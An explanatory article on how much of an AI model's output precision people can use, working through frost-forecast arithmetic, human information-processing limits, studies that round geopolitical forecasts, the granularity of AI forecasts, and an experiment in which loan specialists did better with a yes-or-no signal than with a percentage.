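# How much of an AI model's precision people can use

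## What precision is and what limits a person's use of it

The precision of an AI model's output is how finely it distinguishes between cases. A forecast of a 37% chance of frost distinguishes tonight from a night with a 36% chance, while "unlikely" could describe both nights and many others. AI models now produce very detailed output, such as probabilities to the decimal, game strategies with exact frequencies, and written answers that run to pages. The person using it often has one coarse choice to make, such as whether to cover the fruit trees, grant the loan or see a doctor. How much of the detail affects that choice, and whether the rest matters, depends partly on psychology and partly on arithmetic. In experiments, coarser output improved some decisions but discarded useful information in others.

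### Precision, accuracy, calibration and coarsening

A fruit grower receives a frost forecast every evening, in a valley where frost comes on 10 spring nights out of 100. A forecast of 37% is more precise than "unlikely", but it may still be inaccurate. Accuracy is how close the output comes to what happens. A common measure for probabilities is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if frost comes and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 37% scores (0.37 − 1)², or about 0.40, if frost comes, and 0.37², or about 0.14, if it doesn't.

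A model is calibrated if events happen as often as its stated probabilities imply. For example, frost should come on 37 of every 100 nights for which the model gives 37%. Frost comes on 10% of nights in this valley, so a model that gives 10% every evening is perfectly calibrated, but the grower learns nothing from it about tonight in particular. A better model might give 40% on 20 of 100 nights, 8 of which bring frost, and 2.5% on the other 80, 2 of which do. It is also calibrated, but it separates risky nights from safe ones, and its Brier score is lower, at 0.0675 compared with 0.09 for the constant forecast.

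Coarsening replaces a fine-grained output with one that has fewer possible values. A probability of 37% may become 40%, an amber light, the word "unlikely", or silence from an alarm that sounds only above 50%. The alarm is a binary signal because it shows only whether the probability is above a threshold. The uncoarsened probability is a continuous score. A coarse output can still be calibrated, which matters in the experiment with loan specialists.

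Information theory measures the size of all these outputs in bits. One bit is the information needed to decide between two equally likely alternatives, and an output with *n* possible values holds at most log₂(*n*) bits.

| Output | Possible values | Most it can hold (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage with one decimal | 1,001 | 10.0 |
| Whole percentage | 101 | 6.7 |
| Percentage to the nearest ten | 11 | 3.5 |
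| Seven verbal categories, as on some forecasters' scales | 7 | 2.8 |
| Red, amber or green | 3 | 1.6 |
| Yes or no | 2 | 1.0 |

These figures are maximums, reached only if all of an output's values occur equally often. An alarm that sounds on 20 nights in 100, for example, carries 0.72 bits a night. Bits also don't measure how useful a distinction is. In a valley with frost one night in ten, knowing in advance whether frost will come takes only 0.47 bits a night. A whole percentage can carry about fourteen times that. The extra capacity can only distinguish degrees of risk, and whether those distinctions are useful depends on what the grower can do with them.

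### Where the detail goes

Detail can be lost in the model, the interface, the reader or the list of available actions before it can affect a decision.

A model's output may be more precise than the model itself. A program can show a 37.42% chance of frost when its inputs, say two thermometers and a cloud sensor, distinguish only a dozen kinds of night. The last digits then come only from the arithmetic. The output can also be less precise than the model, as when a chatbot that could have given a number writes that frost is "possible".

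The interface is everything between the model and the person's eye. Its designer may choose to round values, show them as colours, or hide those below a cut-off. These choices lose precision, but because they are design choices, they can be reversed. Most experiments on precision vary the interface and keep the model fixed.

The reader may overlook the number, misunderstand it, forget it, or give it less weight than its accuracy deserves. Researchers call this last habit automation neglect. The reader may also have information that the model lacks. For example, the grower may know that cold air pools in the lower orchard. Such private information can make a small difference between two forecasts important.

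The last limit is the set of available actions. The grower can cover the trees or leave them bare, so the choice holds at most one bit. Even if the grower receives the exact percentage and reasons about it perfectly, 5.7 of its possible 6.7 bits cannot affect the choice. This by itself does no harm. A grower who covers the trees at 37% would also cover them at 64%, so an interface that removes the difference between those numbers does not harm that grower. Merging two forecasts on which the grower would have acted differently does cause harm, and only private information could make up for it.

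### What people can take in

People who argue for simpler output often cite the limits of the human mind. Several of these limits are well measured, but the measurements are of different things.

The oldest finding concerns absolute judgement, which means identifying a single stimulus without another to compare it with. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller collected experiments in which people heard a tone, or tasted a salt solution, and had to identify which of several it was. Listeners made no mistakes with two or three tones, but many with five or more. As the experimenters added tones, the information in the listeners' answers about which tone had been played levelled off at about 2.5 bits, equivalent to identifying about six pitches without error. The limit was 2.3 bits for loudness and 1.9 for saltiness. Across all the single-dimension tests Miller collected, the average was 2.6 bits,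 or six to seven categories, with a range of 3 to 15 categories.

That is close to the 2.8 bits of a seven-word scale, but the experiments don't show that a person can use only about seven levels of risk. They asked people to label a bare sensation, whereas a printed number is already labeled, and people read "37%" without error. The limit does apply to displays that turn risk into a sensation. Brightness gave about 2.3 bits, so a reader without a key can identify about five levels on a map that shades risk from pale to dark. A pointer between two end marks gives 10 to 15 distinguishable positions, and a numeral printed beside it conveys all 101 levels.

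Working memory, which holds what a person is thinking about now, sets another limit. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Thought* (2025) puts its capacity at five to nine items by Miller's count and around four by more recent counts. Miller saw that the limit depends on the number of items and hardly on how many bits they carry. People could repeat about nine binary digits, which carry one bit each, and about five random words, which carry roughly ten bits each. He thought it a coincidence that a number near seven appears in both working memory and absolute judgement. One experimenter trained himself to group binary digits in fives and name each group, and could then repeat about 40 digits. "37%" is one familiar item, or at most two, so dropping a digit from it frees almost no memory. Separate probabilities for twenty diseases are too many to hold at once, even if each is a single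 word.

Reading speed limits how much of a long answer a person can use. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026), a review of what language does to perception and thought, cites a reading speed of 238 words a minute for non-fiction. At that speed, a chatbot's 1,000-word answer takes a little over four minutes to read. Someone who gives it one minute will read about a quarter of it, or skim.

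The figure that has attracted most attention is much more general. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, put the information throughput of human behaviour at about 10 bits per second, against roughly a billion bits per second that the senses collect. Their standard example is a typist copying a manuscript. An advanced typist produces 120 words a minute, which is 2 words a second. At 5 characters a word that makes 10 keystrokes a second. A keyboard has dozens of keys, so each keystroke might seem to carry five or six bits, but English is so predictable that each further character adds only about one bit. Hence

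2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s.

Meister also explained the result in an interview in The Transmitter, *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*. He said the typist could produce any of about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second, which is about 10 bits.

The measure counts only differences that matter to the task. As Jiang (2026) explains in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, an essay on brain–computer interfaces, pressing a different key changes the text and counts as information, but pressing the same key harder doesn't. Zheng and Meister applied this measure to many other feats. A champion who solves a Rubik's cube blindfolded first inspects it for about 5.5 seconds. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so the champion takes in 11.8 bits per second. A record holder who memorised 1,467 binary digits in five minutes took in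 4.9 bits per second, and memorising the order of a shuffled pack of cards in under 13 seconds works out to 17.7 bits per second.

The cube is fairly good evidence that slow fingers don't explain the typist's low rate, because inspecting it involves almost no hand movement and still takes about as long as solving it. Other entries in Zheng and Meister's own table are harder to reconcile with such a low rate. They include 28 to 45 bits per second for reading, 39 for speech and 30 to 50 for recognising objects. Zheng and Meister reply that the speech figure still includes much of the redundancy of language. They get 13 bits per second when they apply their typing method to a talk at 160 words a minute. Their reading figure assumes that the eye takes in seven to nine letters every fifth or quarter of a second. The same conversion gives about 20 bits per second for the slower reading rate that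 Xie and Alanwar cite. The typist is also unusually good. The New York Times (2024) reported that the 168,000 volunteers in the underlying typing study averaged 51 words a minute, which would be just over 4 bits per second.

Other critics say the estimate leaves things out. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times that including the unconscious signals the body uses to stand, walk and recover from a trip would give a vastly higher rate, though he found the argument convincing for conscious tasks. Meister accepts part of this criticism. *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought*, Neith's article for Caltech's magazine, reports Meister's caveat that the activities he and Zheng measured involve mostly conscious processing. Jiang adds that all the estimates come from people acting through ordinary bodies on fixed tasks, so a faster inner stream of plans or meanings remains possible.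 *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* (Wu, Dufford and colleagues, 2016) gives a lower estimate of 3 to 4 bits per second for cognitive control, which selects what reaches conscious attention. The study varied how uncertain a stimulus was and how long people saw it. Estimates for deliberate tasks span a factor of ten, and ten bits per second looks like a fair middle value.

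The exact rate hardly matters for a single forecast. At 10 bits per second, a person can process a whole-number percentage in two thirds of a second, and at the rate Wu and colleagues found, in about two seconds. A grower with an evening to decide has time for either. These limits matter for long texts, crowded screens and unlabelled shades of colour, but they do not by themselves show that the digits in "37%" are wasted. Measurements of pitch, memory or typing cannot settle whether the grower would do anything at 37% that they wouldn't do at 41%.

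### When a digit changes the choice

Suppose that covering the trees costs 20, whether or not frost comes, and protects them completely. Frost on bare trees causes a loss of 100. If the probability of frost is *p*, leaving the trees bare costs 100*p* on average. The two options cost the same at *p* = 0.20, and above that the grower should cover the trees. This probability, at which the grower should switch from one action to the other, is called the decision threshold. In problems of this form, it equals the cost of protection divided by the loss.

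A person who chooses wrongly loses the difference between the two averages, which is 100 times the distance between the probability and the threshold. A grower who leaves the trees unprotected loses an extra 17 on average when the probability is 37%, 3 when it is 23%, and 1 when it is 21%. The loss is therefore smallest when the probability is so close to the threshold that a person would need fine digits to choose correctly.

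Rounding to the nearest 10 points moves a forecast by at most 5 points. It can therefore lead the grower to the wrong decision only when the true probability is within 5 points of the threshold, and it costs at most 5 per decision. The average cost is far lower. Forecasts between 15% and 25% all appear as 20%, so a grower who covers at "20%" or more goes wrong only on nights when the unrounded forecast is between 15% and 20%. If forecasts were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, that would be one night in twenty. The average waste on those nights would be 2.5, which comes to about 0.13 a night over the season. But the maximum cost grows with the possible loss, so where the loss is a million, the same rounding can cost 50,000. Even the small average cost adds up for an institution that makes the same decision thousands of times.

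Where the boundaries between categories fall matters more than how many categories there are. An alarm set at 20% has only two states, but it causes this grower no waste, which is better than the rounded scale does with eleven values. An alarm set at 50% also has two states, but a grower who waits for it leaves the trees unprotected at 49%, and the average waste is 29.

Over the valley's 100 nights, a grower whose forecast is always 10% never covers, and the ten frosts cost 1,000. With a model that forecasts either 40% or 2.5%, the grower covers on the 20 risky nights for 400 and loses 200 to two frosts on the other nights. The total is 600, a saving of 400. A finer model splits the 20 risky nights into ten at 30%, with three frosts, and ten at 50%, with five. Its Brier score is slightly better, at 0.0655, but the grower still covers on all 20 nights, so the total stays at 600.

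A neighbour with more expensive covers, at 45 a night, has a threshold of 45% and does gain from the split. When the forecast is "40%" for all 20 nights, the neighbour leaves the trees bare and loses 800 to frost. With the finer forecast, the neighbour spends 450 on covers for the ten nights at 50% and loses 300 to frost on the ten at 30%. The total is 750, a saving of 50. Any set of categories can suit one threshold and fail another, and a model's designer seldom knows the thresholds of everyone who will use it.

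Private information has a similar effect even for a single user. An alarm set at 20% stays silent on two nights with frost forecasts of 18% and 2%. On both evenings, the grower's thermometer in the lower orchard gives a reading that occurs twice as often before frost as before a mild night. If the model's forecast does not already reflect that reading, the odds of frost double, which raises the 18% to about 31%, above the threshold, and the 2% to only about 4%. A grower who sees the forecasts can therefore cover on the first night only, but one who has just the alarm can't tell the two nights apart.

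The finer forecast left no one worse off in any of these calculations, and a general theorem explains why. Paxton (2026), in *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence*, dates the result to 1951, when the statistician David Blackwell worked out how to compare sources of information. In his theorem, one signal is a "garbling" of another if someone could produce it from the other alone, by rounding, relabelling or adding noise. The rounded forecast and the alarm are both garblings of the full forecast. According to *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* (2026), one signal is a garbling of another exactly when every Bayesian decision maker, in every decision problem, can expect to do at least as well with the original. A user who reasons correctly can therefore expect to do at least as well with the full forecast as with the rounded one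 or the alarm.

The easy half of the proof is that a person with the fine signal can always coarsen it privately and then do whatever they would have done with the coarse one. For the harder half, *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives a geometric argument that if one signal is not a garbling of another, there is some decision in which a person would earn strictly more with the first signal than with the second. The theorem therefore can't rank the alarm set at 20% against the alarm set at 50%, because neither can be made from the other and each suits some grower better.

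Blackwell's theorem depends mostly on the assumption that the user is Bayesian. A Bayesian user knows how often each signal goes with each outcome, combines it correctly with everything else they know, and works out which action is best on average, all without using any time or attention. Real readers may treat every number between 20% and 80% as "maybe", stop trusting a forecast after one miss, or focus on the last digits of one value and overlook the next value. They may make mistakes in the private coarsening that the short half of the proof relies on, and an interface that does the coarsening for them may help. The theorem assumes that users never make these mistakes, which experiments with people can test.

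## Rounding 888,328 geopolitical forecasts

In 1961 President Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed forces, to assess a plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs and overthrow Fidel Castro. The chiefs privately put the chance of success at about 30%, but their written report said only that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The report's author, Brigadier General David Gray, later said he had expected readers to take this as "not too good". Kennedy took it as favourable, and the invasion failed. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) uses the episode to introduce a test of how much information such wording discards.

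Kennedy's adviser lost precision by choosing a phrase, and Kennedy then took the phrase to mean the wrong probability. Official word scales address such misreadings by defining the words. The US Director of National Intelligence's 2015 standard has seven categories, in which "even chance" means 45–55% and "almost certain" means 95–99%. The National Intelligence Council has used seven categories of equal width. In practice, reports are often vaguer. A 2017 assessment of Russian interference in the US election printed a seven-step scale but used none of its terms in the key judgements. The CIA and the FBI had "high confidence" that Vladimir Putin had tried to help Donald Trump win, and the National Security Agency had "moderate confidence". Formally, confidence describes how sound the basis for a conclusion is, not how probable the conclusion is, but Friedman and colleagues found that many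 analysts use the two interchangeably, which leaves three categories (low, moderate and high). Phrases such as "we assess" leave only two, because they imply only that a statement is more likely to be true than false.

Analysts defend this vagueness by arguing that world politics is too complex for finer estimates to mean anything. If they are right, rounding a large set of numerical forecasts should not make them less accurate.

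### How the study worked

The forecasts came from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that competed in tournaments run by a US intelligence research agency between 2011 and 2015. Volunteers typed percentages into a website to answer questions such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb before a given date. Friedman and colleagues analysed forecasts on 380 yes-or-no questions from the 1,832 people who had made at least 25 forecasts in a year. The project randomly assigned people to work alone or in teams, and gave a randomly chosen group an hour of training in probability. Each year it named the top 2% "superforecasters".

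The researchers divided the scale from 0 to 100% into bins, replaced every forecast with the midpoint of its bin, and recalculated the Brier score. With three bins, for example, every forecast above 66.7% became 83.3%. They calculated the percentage change in each group's score on each question. Forecasts on the same question are not independent, so the 888,328 forecasts provide only 380 data points. The table shows how much worse the scores became on average, with the median in brackets.

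| Scale | All forecasters | Untrained individuals | Trained teams | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before rounding (mean Brier score) | 0.153 | 0.189 | 0.136 | 0.093 |
| Official seven-word scale | 0.7% (0.9%) | 0.5% (0.6%) | 0.8% (0.9%) | 6.1% (1.7%) |
| Seven equal bins | 1.9% (1.2%) | 0.5% (0.2%) | 3.3% (2.4%) | 40.4% (10.2%) |
| Three bins | 11.8% (7.3%) | 5.9% (3.6%) | 17.8% (11.0%) | 236.1% (54.7%) |
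| Two bins | 31.4% (22.1%) | 15.0% (9.9%) | 48.6% (30.1%) | 562.0% (141.7%) |

Across the whole group, rounding the forecasts to seven well-chosen words kept almost all the information in the percentages, but rounding to two or three categories did not. Coarse rounding removed about three times as much information from trained teams' forecasts as from untrained individuals'. Because the project assigned training and teamwork at random, they probably added real detail to the forecasts.

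### Why the best forecasters lost most

A forecaster who gives 98% to an event that happens scores 0.02², or 0.0004. Rounding into three bins turns the 98% into 83.3%, and the score becomes about 0.028, which is 69 times as high. A forecaster who gave 70% to the same event would go from 0.09 to 0.028 and gain from the rounding, but only by luck. To remove the luck, suppose that events with a forecast of *p* happen with frequency *p*, and that rounding changes the forecast to *r*. The average Brier score is then

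*p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)².

The first term is the error that remains even with a perfect probability, and the second is the error that rounding adds. At 98%, rounding to three bins more than doubles the average score, from 0.020 to 0.041. At 70%, it raises the score by about 8%, from 0.210 to 0.228. Rounding adds similar amounts of error to the two forecasts, but the confident one had much less error to begin with. Superforecasters made many confident forecasts that proved right. Their median Brier score was 0.032, compared with 0.162 for untrained individuals.

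This also explains why the means in the table are so much higher than the medians. If every superforecaster had given 98% on one question and the event had happened, rounding into three bins would have raised the score on that question by about 6,800%. One such question among 380 adds 18 percentage points to the mean. The medians therefore better represent a typical question, and they are still large for superforecasters.

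The formula also gives a rough value for each digit. If forecasts are calibrated and spread evenly within bins of width *w*, rounding adds an average of *w*²/12 to the Brier score. Seven equal bins should then add 0.0017, or 1.1% of the whole group's score of 0.153, which is close to the median loss that Friedman and colleagues measured. Rounding to the nearest 10 points should add 0.0008, and rounding to the nearest 5 only 0.0002. Using only two or three bins adds more than the formula predicts because real forecasts cluster near the ends of the scale, far from the bins' midpoints, and 19% of the forecasts in these data were exactly 0 or 100%.

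For superforecasters, the official scale did better than seven equal bins because its end categories are narrow. The official scale rounds a 98% forecast to about 97%, while seven equal bins round it to 92.9%.

When the researchers rounded only forecasts below 14% or above 86%, using seven equal bins, the whole group's median score improved by 0.5%, or by 7.5% under a logarithmic score, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily. Many people had been too sure, and rounding 99% down to 93% corrected some of that. But superforecasters' median Brier score became 32% worse in the same ranges. Rounding can therefore make an overconfident forecaster more accurate, but moving every extreme forecast inward by a suitable amount could do the same while keeping different forecasts distinct.

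### What a worse score means for a decision

Rounding can worsen the Brier score even if the forecasts still distinguish the same cases. The frost model that gives 40% on 20 nights and 2.5% on the other 80 has a score of 0.0675. Rounding to three bins changes its forecasts to 50% and 16.7%, and the score rises by 27%, to 0.0856. With a decision threshold of 20%, the grower still covers the trees on the same 20 nights.

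*Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) divides the Brier score into three parts that make this clear. Uncertainty depends only on how often the event happens, and is 0.09 in this valley. Resolution measures how far the forecasts separate frequent from rare cases. It lowers the score by 0.0225, and rounding doesn't change it. Reliability measures calibration, and here it accounts for the entire loss from rounding. A reader who knew the model's record could eliminate that loss by relabeling the bins. Friedman and colleagues partly addressed this problem by repeating their analysis with the average forecast in each bin instead of the midpoint. Their findings held, so badly placed labels don't fully explain the losses in the table.

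Nobody in the study acted on a forecast, so the study measures how much information was available to a decision maker, not how much of it anyone would use. The researchers accept that a change from 70% to 80% often makes no difference to a decision. They argue that officials make so many decisions that some will fall near a threshold, and that nobody can know in advance which ones. This is a good argument for an intelligence agency but a weaker one for a person making a single choice.

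The study also had no group that forecast in words. Everyone gave percentages, which the researchers later rounded. They reply that an analyst has to place a judgement on the number line before choosing a word from an official scale, and that nobody can score "high confidence" without first deciding what number it stands for. Their method probably understates the damage done by undefined phrases, because it assumes that the reader knows the boundaries of each bin, which Kennedy did not.

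The data provide little evidence about single percentage points because about three quarters of the forecasts were already round. Forecasters chose multiples of 10 for 49% of their forecasts and other multiples of 5 for another 25%. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) quotes an earlier analysis of the tournament, which found that superforecasters, by contrast, most often gave numbers that were not multiples of 5.

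Friedman and colleagues estimated how precise each person's forecasts were by finding the smallest number of equal bins the forecasts could be rounded into without a statistically detectable loss of accuracy. Superforecasters averaged 11.3 bins, which is about as precise as rounding to the nearest 10 percentage points. Training raised a person's number by about 0.65 bins, while education and numeracy made no clear difference. People who had answered more questions had higher numbers, partly because a longer record makes small losses easier to detect. The 11.3 average is therefore better read as a minimum than as the point beyond which extra digits are noise.

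### Stating the digits and how firm they are

Even if the digits contain information, they may mislead readers. The National Intelligence Council explained in 2007 that it avoided numerical probabilities because they "would imply more rigor than we intend". *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) gives this worry some support, reporting that people usually read multiples of 5 as approximations but a number such as 52 as exact. So an analyst who writes "52%" after a minute's thought may seem to have done a calculation.

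Lewis's *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty* proposes stating the exact figure and saying separately how firm it is. A forecaster might put the chance of famine in South Sudan at 12% and add that five more hours of work would probably move the estimate by 6 percentage points. Writing "roughly 10%" discards part of the estimate without showing how rough it is. If the estimate is then multiplied by other figures in a longer calculation, using 10% instead of 12% makes each product one sixth too low.

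Lewis argues that rounding can cause a real loss that is too small to detect, so the lack of measurable harm doesn't show that most forecasters' last digits are worthless, as some people claim. The formula above supports this, since a loss of 0.0002 would be undetectable in almost any individual's record. Lewis also claims that rounding should never improve accuracy, which is too strong, because it did improve ordinary forecasters' extreme estimates. Some people object that a decision is too fragile to trust if it depends on the difference between 10% and 12%. Lewis agrees that such a decision calls for more research, but argues that someone who has to choose now should still use the best estimate available. Lewis recommends less detail for trivial matters, such as a friend going into town who says they'll be "back in quarter of an hour-ish".

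Lewis's method relies on forecasters to judge their own firmness. A different proposal measures precision by adding random noise to past forecasts. It converts each probability to log odds, where adding one bit doubles the odds, for example from 50% to 67% or from 96% to 98%. The forecaster's precision is the amount of noise, in bits, that makes the score noticeably worse. On this scale 99% and 99.9% are far apart, as they should be, and noise doesn't produce the lucky improvements that rounding does in small samples.

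With the logarithmic score, however, the method can't detect whether the digits contain information. That score is the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. For any forecast, the score if the event happens minus the score if it doesn't is the log odds. Noise that averages zero leaves the average log odds unchanged, so it lowers the average score by the same amount whether or not the event happens. The method would therefore assign the same precision to an expert and a person guessing at random if they gave the same set of numbers. Rounding is a better test in this respect because, if each bin is labelled with the actual frequency of its events, merging 88% with 98% lowers the score only when the events at 98% happen more often.

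### How fine AI forecasts are

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. *Not So Fast*, from Good Judgment, the company that employs superforecasters, objected that the human forecasts dated from 2024. A contest with current human forecasters on the forecasting site Metaculus gave a similar result. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference well within chance. The professionals' lead had been 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025.

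If these systems achieve their scores in the way superforecasters do, coarse rounding would discard much of the value of their forecasts, but equal scores alone don't prove that they do. On some ForecastBench questions, the systems receive a prediction market's current price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 of the benchmark's forecasters did worse than the price they were given and that none reliably beat it. Some of the fine detail in the systems' forecasts may therefore come from the market.

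Part of any single AI forecast is also random, because language models choose their words by sampling. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) asked a model 965 questions about news events, five times each. The individual forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.1861, and the median of the five scored 0.1788. After training that rewarded good Brier scores, these fell to 0.1648 and 0.1610. The average score of several forecasts equals the score of their mean plus their variance. If the medians were close to the means, the original model's answers to one question typically varied by about 9 percentage points, and the trained model's by about 6. A single answer of 37% from the trained model could almost as easily have been 31% or 43%. For these models, taking the median of five answers improved the score by 0.004 to 0.007, more than the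 roughly 0.0008 gained by not rounding forecasts to the nearest 10%.

Models' stated numbers can also be much coarser than their format suggests. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to answer exam and mathematics questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. The models used only 15 to 28 different values, and their ratings contained 0.95 to 1.88 bits of information, out of a possible 6.66. GPT-5.2 gave 95 for 42% of its answers, and 85% of those were correct. For every model, a scale from 0 to 20 separated right from wrong answers better than the 0 to 100 scale, while a scale from 0 to 5 did worst. The 0 to 20 scale could help because it changed how the models produced their ratings, whereas rounding the 0 to 100 ratings afterwards could not have added information.

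Some of the lost detail still exists inside the model. Before a model writes "95", it assigns a probability to every possible digit, and the written number shows only the digits it chose. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, recovered some of this detail by averaging the possible digits, weighted by their probabilities. For example, if the tens digit is 9 with probability 0.8 and 8 with probability 0.2, it contributes 88 instead of 90. On a task of labelling short texts as positive or negative, one model stated eight different confidence values, and averaging produced 630.

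The finer values helped a user who wanted to keep only answers that were at least 98% accurate as a group. The user had to reject 39.7% of the answers with the stated values, because no available cut-off fell in the right place, but only 28.1% with the averaged values. Across four datasets, though, the overall measure of how well confidence picked out errors rose only from 0.713 to 0.736. Most of the new values therefore added little, but they let the user set a threshold where it was needed. *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events* (2025) also applied the approach successfully to future events, using the probabilities inside GPT-4o to produce forecasts with a Brier score of 0.186, 19% better than a baseline that used the same model.

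Rounding helped ordinary people because they were overconfident, and models can be overconfident too. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes a model that, when trained without safeguards, put 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, many of them at exactly 0% or 100%, and gave a probability of 0% to events that were merely unlikely.

Kennedy's problem also arises when a chatbot answers in words. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) tested what probabilities 19 models assign to various words. The models put "possible" at about 51% on average, compared with 37% in a summary of 20 studies of people. They also gave "unlikely" a higher probability than people do, so a patient who reads that side effects are "unlikely" may infer a lower probability than the model assigns to the word. The researchers then gave each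 model a number, asked for a matching word, and asked separately what number that word meant. GPT-5.5's answers differed from the original numbers by 4.5 points on average, slightly worse than the 3.6-point average error from rounding evenly spread forecasts into seven equal bins. Four of the smaller models had average errors above 25 points, the error a model would average by always answering 50.

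## Loan specialists shown a percentage or a yes-or-no signal

Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, paid loan specialists to approve or deny applications with an AI model's help. The specialists had to act on the model's forecasts, which nobody had to do in the tournament. They made better decisions when they saw only whether the model put an applicant's chance of repaying above 50% than when they saw the percentage.

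Blackwell's theorem rules this out for people who reason correctly, so the cause must be how people use the percentage. "Calibrated" in the paper's title means that the designer tunes the cut-off. It doesn't refer to calibrated probabilities.

### How removing information can help

A specialist reads the application, estimates the chance of repayment, and then sees the model's score. For most combinations of estimate and score, a biased specialist and a correct reasoner would make the same decision. The bias does harm only in the remaining combinations, which Dreyfuss and Hoong call the disagreement region. Their theory applies to any bias that meets its assumptions, mainly that a higher score never makes the specialist less willing to approve. Automation neglect fits this assumption, and so does correlation neglect, in which people treat two sources as independent although both draw on the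 same facts, and so count those facts twice.

Suppose the model's scores are calibrated and spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the model has already used everything in the application, and correct approvals and correct denials are worth the same. A specialist who reasons correctly then ignores their own estimate and approves every applicant who scores above 50%. A biased specialist instead averages the score with their own estimate. If that estimate is 30%, the average exceeds 50% only when the score exceeds 70%, so the specialist wrongly denies everyone in the disagreement region, from 50% to 70%.

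Suppose the specialist instead sees a binary signal, "yes" for scores above 50% and "no" for scores below. The scores behind "yes" average 75%. The specialist averages 75% with 30%, gets 52.5%, and approves. The scores behind "no" average 25%, which leads to 27.5% and a denial. The specialist therefore follows the signal in both cases, and the disagreement region disappears. A score of 55% was too low to change this specialist's decision, but the signal pools it with scores such as 95%, and their average is high enough. One applicant in five scores between 50% and 70%, and 60% of these repay. Approving these applicants instead of denying them raises accuracy on this group from 40% to 60%, which raises the specialist's overall accuracy by 4 percentage points.

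The same signal lowers accuracy by 16 points for a specialist whose own estimate is 20%. With the full score, this specialist approves applicants who score above 80%, of whom 90% would repay. With the signal, even a "yes" produces an average of only 47.5%, so the specialist denies everyone. If specialists' own estimates also ranged evenly from 0 to 100%, whatever the model's score, the signal would lower average accuracy by about 4 points. Coarsening helps in this example only if most specialists hold moderate enough views for the signal to change their decisions. Dreyfuss and Hoong treat the net effect as an empirical question.

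Braghieri (2026) gives a general condition under which coarsening removes the harm completely in *Paternalistic Information Design*. The categories must be "safe", meaning that the biased reader takes the best action in each, and "lossless", meaning that merging the cases loses nothing of value. The 50% signal is safe and lossless for the specialist at 30%, but lossless and unsafe for the specialist at 20%. Braghieri also proves that biased reasoning is hardest to correct in the decisions where information is most valuable.

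### Where to put the cut

A designer who knew the specialist's own estimate for each applicant could choose the cutoff accordingly. Dreyfuss and Hoong prove that some binary signal would then always beat the full score for a biased reader. If the specialist's own estimate is 20%, a cutoff just above 60% works. The scores that produce a "yes" then average slightly more than 80%, just enough for the specialist to approve. The specialist therefore approves everyone above the cutoff, instead of only those scoring above 80%, and is right 8 percentage points more often than with the full score.

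Designers usually don't know these estimates and need one cutoff for everyone. Moving the cutoff changes both the recommendation and who follows it. For people who follow the signal anyway, the best cutoff in the example is 50%, the threshold that someone with only the model's score would use. A 60% cutoff would give a "no" to applicants between 50% and 60%, although 55% of them repay, and would lower each follower's accuracy by 1 point.

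Moving the cut has a less predictable effect on which specialists follow the signal. With a cut at 50%, the signal sways specialists whose own estimates lie between 25% and 75%. With a cut at 60%, that range becomes 20% to 70%, so the signal starts to sway some pessimists and stops swaying some optimists. This hardly matters if few specialists have estimates near the edges of the range, and the best single cut then stays close to 50%. Dreyfuss and Hoong's proof also requires that the cases in which people follow the signal resemble the rest. This is automatically true when the specialists have no private information, because their estimates then add no information to the score.

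### What 149 specialists did

In October and November 2024, Dreyfuss and Hoong recruited 149 people in the United States who had worked for at least a year as loan officers, underwriters or processors. They averaged 12 years of experience. The participants judged real applications from Home Credit, a multinational lender whose records show who repaid on time. Each application listed the loan amount and yearly payment, along with the applicant's age, income, time in the current job and three outside credit scores. The AI model had all of these details. Given one applicant who repaid on time and one who didn't, it would rate the one who repaid as more likely to do so 79% of the time.

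After ten practice cases, each specialist made ten decisions under each of five conditions, in random order. The specialist saw either no AI output, the model's percentage, or a message saying whether the score was above or below a cutoff of 30%, 50% or 70%. Each correct decision earned 10 cents, so the decision threshold was 50%. The instructions gave the share of applicants who repay and described the model's record, so a specialist could learn how much to rely on a "yes", just as a reader can with a calibrated percentage.

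| What the specialist saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Application only | 67.8% |
| Application and percentage | 69.8% |
| Application and signal cut at 30% | 68.8% |
| Application and signal cut at 50% | 73.8% |
| Application and signal cut at 70% | 66.6% |

Approving everyone would have been right 66% of the time, and following the model at a 50% cutoff would have been right 82% of the time. Showing specialists the percentage raised their accuracy by only 2 points over unaided judgement, a difference that chance could explain. The 50% signal raised it by 6 points, 4 more than the percentage did. Dreyfuss and Hoong write in their introduction that this closed 40% of the gap between accuracy with the percentage and the 82% benchmark, although 4 points out of 12 is closer to a third. Specialists took 42.6 seconds per application with the 50% signal, about 7% less than with the percentage.

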